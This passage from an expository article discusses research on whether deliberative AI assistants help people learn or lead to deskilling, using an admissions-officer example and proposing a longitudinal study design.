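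According to Buçinca and colleagues, earlier research by Gajos and Mamykina suggests that people learn little from a recommendation with an explanation, but may learn from an explanation alone because they have to work out the answer themselves. This supports asking the officer what a 3.6 GPA implies before telling him the AI's recommendation. Leaving him to ask for help might not work, since people less inclined to effortful thinking rarely requested it when it was optional.

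### Feeling that one has learned

The admissions experiment provides only weak evidence of learning. Accuracy with the deliberative assistant tended to rise over the four applicants, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The group with static explanations showed no significant trend, but this doesn't establish that the two groups differed. Participants in the deliberative group had the assistant for all four decisions and weren't tested without it afterwards, so they may have become better at using it without becoming better at judging applicants.

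Participants' own impressions were more positive. Of the 48 people who used the assistant, 18 said it gave them new knowledge or perspectives, and 15 said it helped them reflect and notice their own mistakes. One participant valued learning the percentiles and how similar figures had affected other decisions. He clearly learned some facts, but that doesn't show he would judge the next applicant more accurately.

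Such impressions may be unreliable. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites research in which language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their own accuracy. Someone who mistakes the AI's contribution for their own may see less need to practise.

### Keeping a skill over months

De Jong's paper raises questions but reports no new experiment. Its main criticism is that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and other prompts to reflect in single sessions, which can't show whether professionals keep their skills. An officer might think hard the first time the software prompts him for his strongest objection, but be typing the same sentence by the fiftieth. People similarly learn to dismiss repeated security warnings.

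Even if a prompt keeps working, an officer who questions recommendations only when the software tells him to may never develop the habit himself. He would then be worse off if his employer changed the software. De Jong asks whether this dependence would itself be a form of deskilling.

Adapting the help to each person might reduce the burden, because a novice may need to work without the AI's answer, while an expert may find that tedious. But someone has to decide who counts as a novice, and professionals may resent software that classifies them. Employers who reward speed may also choose a rival product that gives the answer immediately.

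Most of the long-term evidence de Jong cites is about trust and reliance. One exception is a study that followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they used the AI's feedback. The players chose how to use it, so those who improved may have been more motivated. De Jong also cites the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. But that trial measured how physicians performed with the AI available, so it can't show whether using it strengthened or weakened their own skills.

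A proper test of whether deliberation builds skill would randomly assign officers to work for several months with a deliberative AI, with static AI advice or unaided, and then have them all judge new applicants alone. The unaided group is needed because people also learn from ordinary practice, so officers who used the assistant could improve and still perform worse than colleagues who never had it. The researchers could then give everyone recommendations from an unfamiliar AI, some of them wrong, to see whether the officers had learned to judge advice or only knew one model's weaknesses.
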